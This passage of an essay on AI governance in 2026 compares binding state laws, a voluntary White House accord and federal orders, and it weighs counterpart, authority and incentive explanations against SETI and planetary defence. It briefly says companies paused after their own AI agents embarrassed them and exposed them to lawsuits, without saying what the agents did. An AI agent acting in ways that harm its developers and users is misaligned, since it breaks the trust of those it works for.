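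On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". If the force is meant to supervise the accord, no statute gives it the authority to do so.

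Some states have laws that bind AI developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents. Developers write their own frameworks and may revise them, so they decide what to promise, though the state can punish them for breaking those promises. Developers covered by New York's RAISE Act had to start registering in November.

| Measure | When | Who decided | Force |
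|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State | Binding |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge | February 2026 | Company | The pledge was voluntary |
| Order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Federal government | Binding until lifted |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | August and September 2026 | Companies | Voluntary |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Company | Voluntary |
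| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | President and six companies | Voluntary |
| Rule on China's remote access to AI chips | 16 November 2026 | Federal government | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | State | Binding |

European law also changed during the summer, partly in the companies' favour. The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the EU's AI rules came into force on 27 July, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. It is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, and "high-risk" mostly means uses such as sorting job applications. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026. Those harms already had identifiable victims, so in this case a real problem does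 seem to have helped produce a firm rule.

### Which explanation fits best

The lack of a counterpart alone does not easily explain the differences between state and federal AI rules in the United States. California, New York and the federal government all face the same AI models, but the two states passed binding safety laws before the summer's incidents, while the federal government responded to those incidents with an accord.

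A lack of authority doesn't explain the weak rules either. The federal government showed in June that it could make Anthropic switch off two models with a single order. In November it used export law again, this time to keep computing power from Chinese companies. It evidently has power over AI developers and is willing to use it when it sees a threat to security or to its lead over China. The administration believes a general law to slow them down would put that lead at risk. The Associated Press quoted Trump on the day of the accord as vowing never to "stifle" AI.

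Incentives therefore explain most of the pattern. State legislators have less reason to worry about a race with China, and they answer to voters who might suffer from an accident. They can also regulate companies that would find it very costly to leave the state's market. The companies paused after their own agents embarrassed them and exposed them to lawsuits. Governments set up the asteroid network because they all want to avoid an impact and none loses much by joining. Governments have little to gain from a SETI treaty and lose almost nothing by putting it off.

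The other two explanations, incentives and authority, still matter. A counterpart that acts can quickly change people's incentives, as the Hugging Face attack did, and this may be the main way its arrival strengthens rules. Authority determines what people can do once they want to act. OpenAI could stop its own training in a day because it needed nobody's consent, while a group like the Academy could only publish a recommendation, even if it were convinced of a danger.

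SETI lacks a counterpart, a rule-maker with authority and a government with much incentive to act, so its history cannot show which of these matters most. Planetary defence has a real object, capable agencies and a common interest, so it can't separate their effects either. Only AI offers much variation in these conditions, and its record is short. Legislatures usually need more than a few months to respond to an accident, and a binding federal law, which Amodei was proposing in November, could still follow.

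Someone who favours the no-counterpart explanation could also say that the counterpart has not arrived yet. The rules people want are for AGI, and people do not agree that Astra or any other model has reached it. On that view, the incidents of 2026 were a warning, and governments will act when AGI appears. But people could make the same defence after every incident, for as long as they disagree about what AGI is.

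A detection in space could test this explanation more cleanly. Cooper suggests that a vast structure around a star a thousand light-years away would provoke a much weaker reaction than a radio message or a probe in the solar system. If astronomers confirmed such a structure, SETI would have a counterpart for the first time, but governments would have little more reason to hurry than before. If the rules then stayed voluntary for years, that would be good evidence that the lack of a counterpart was not the main reason for their weakness.
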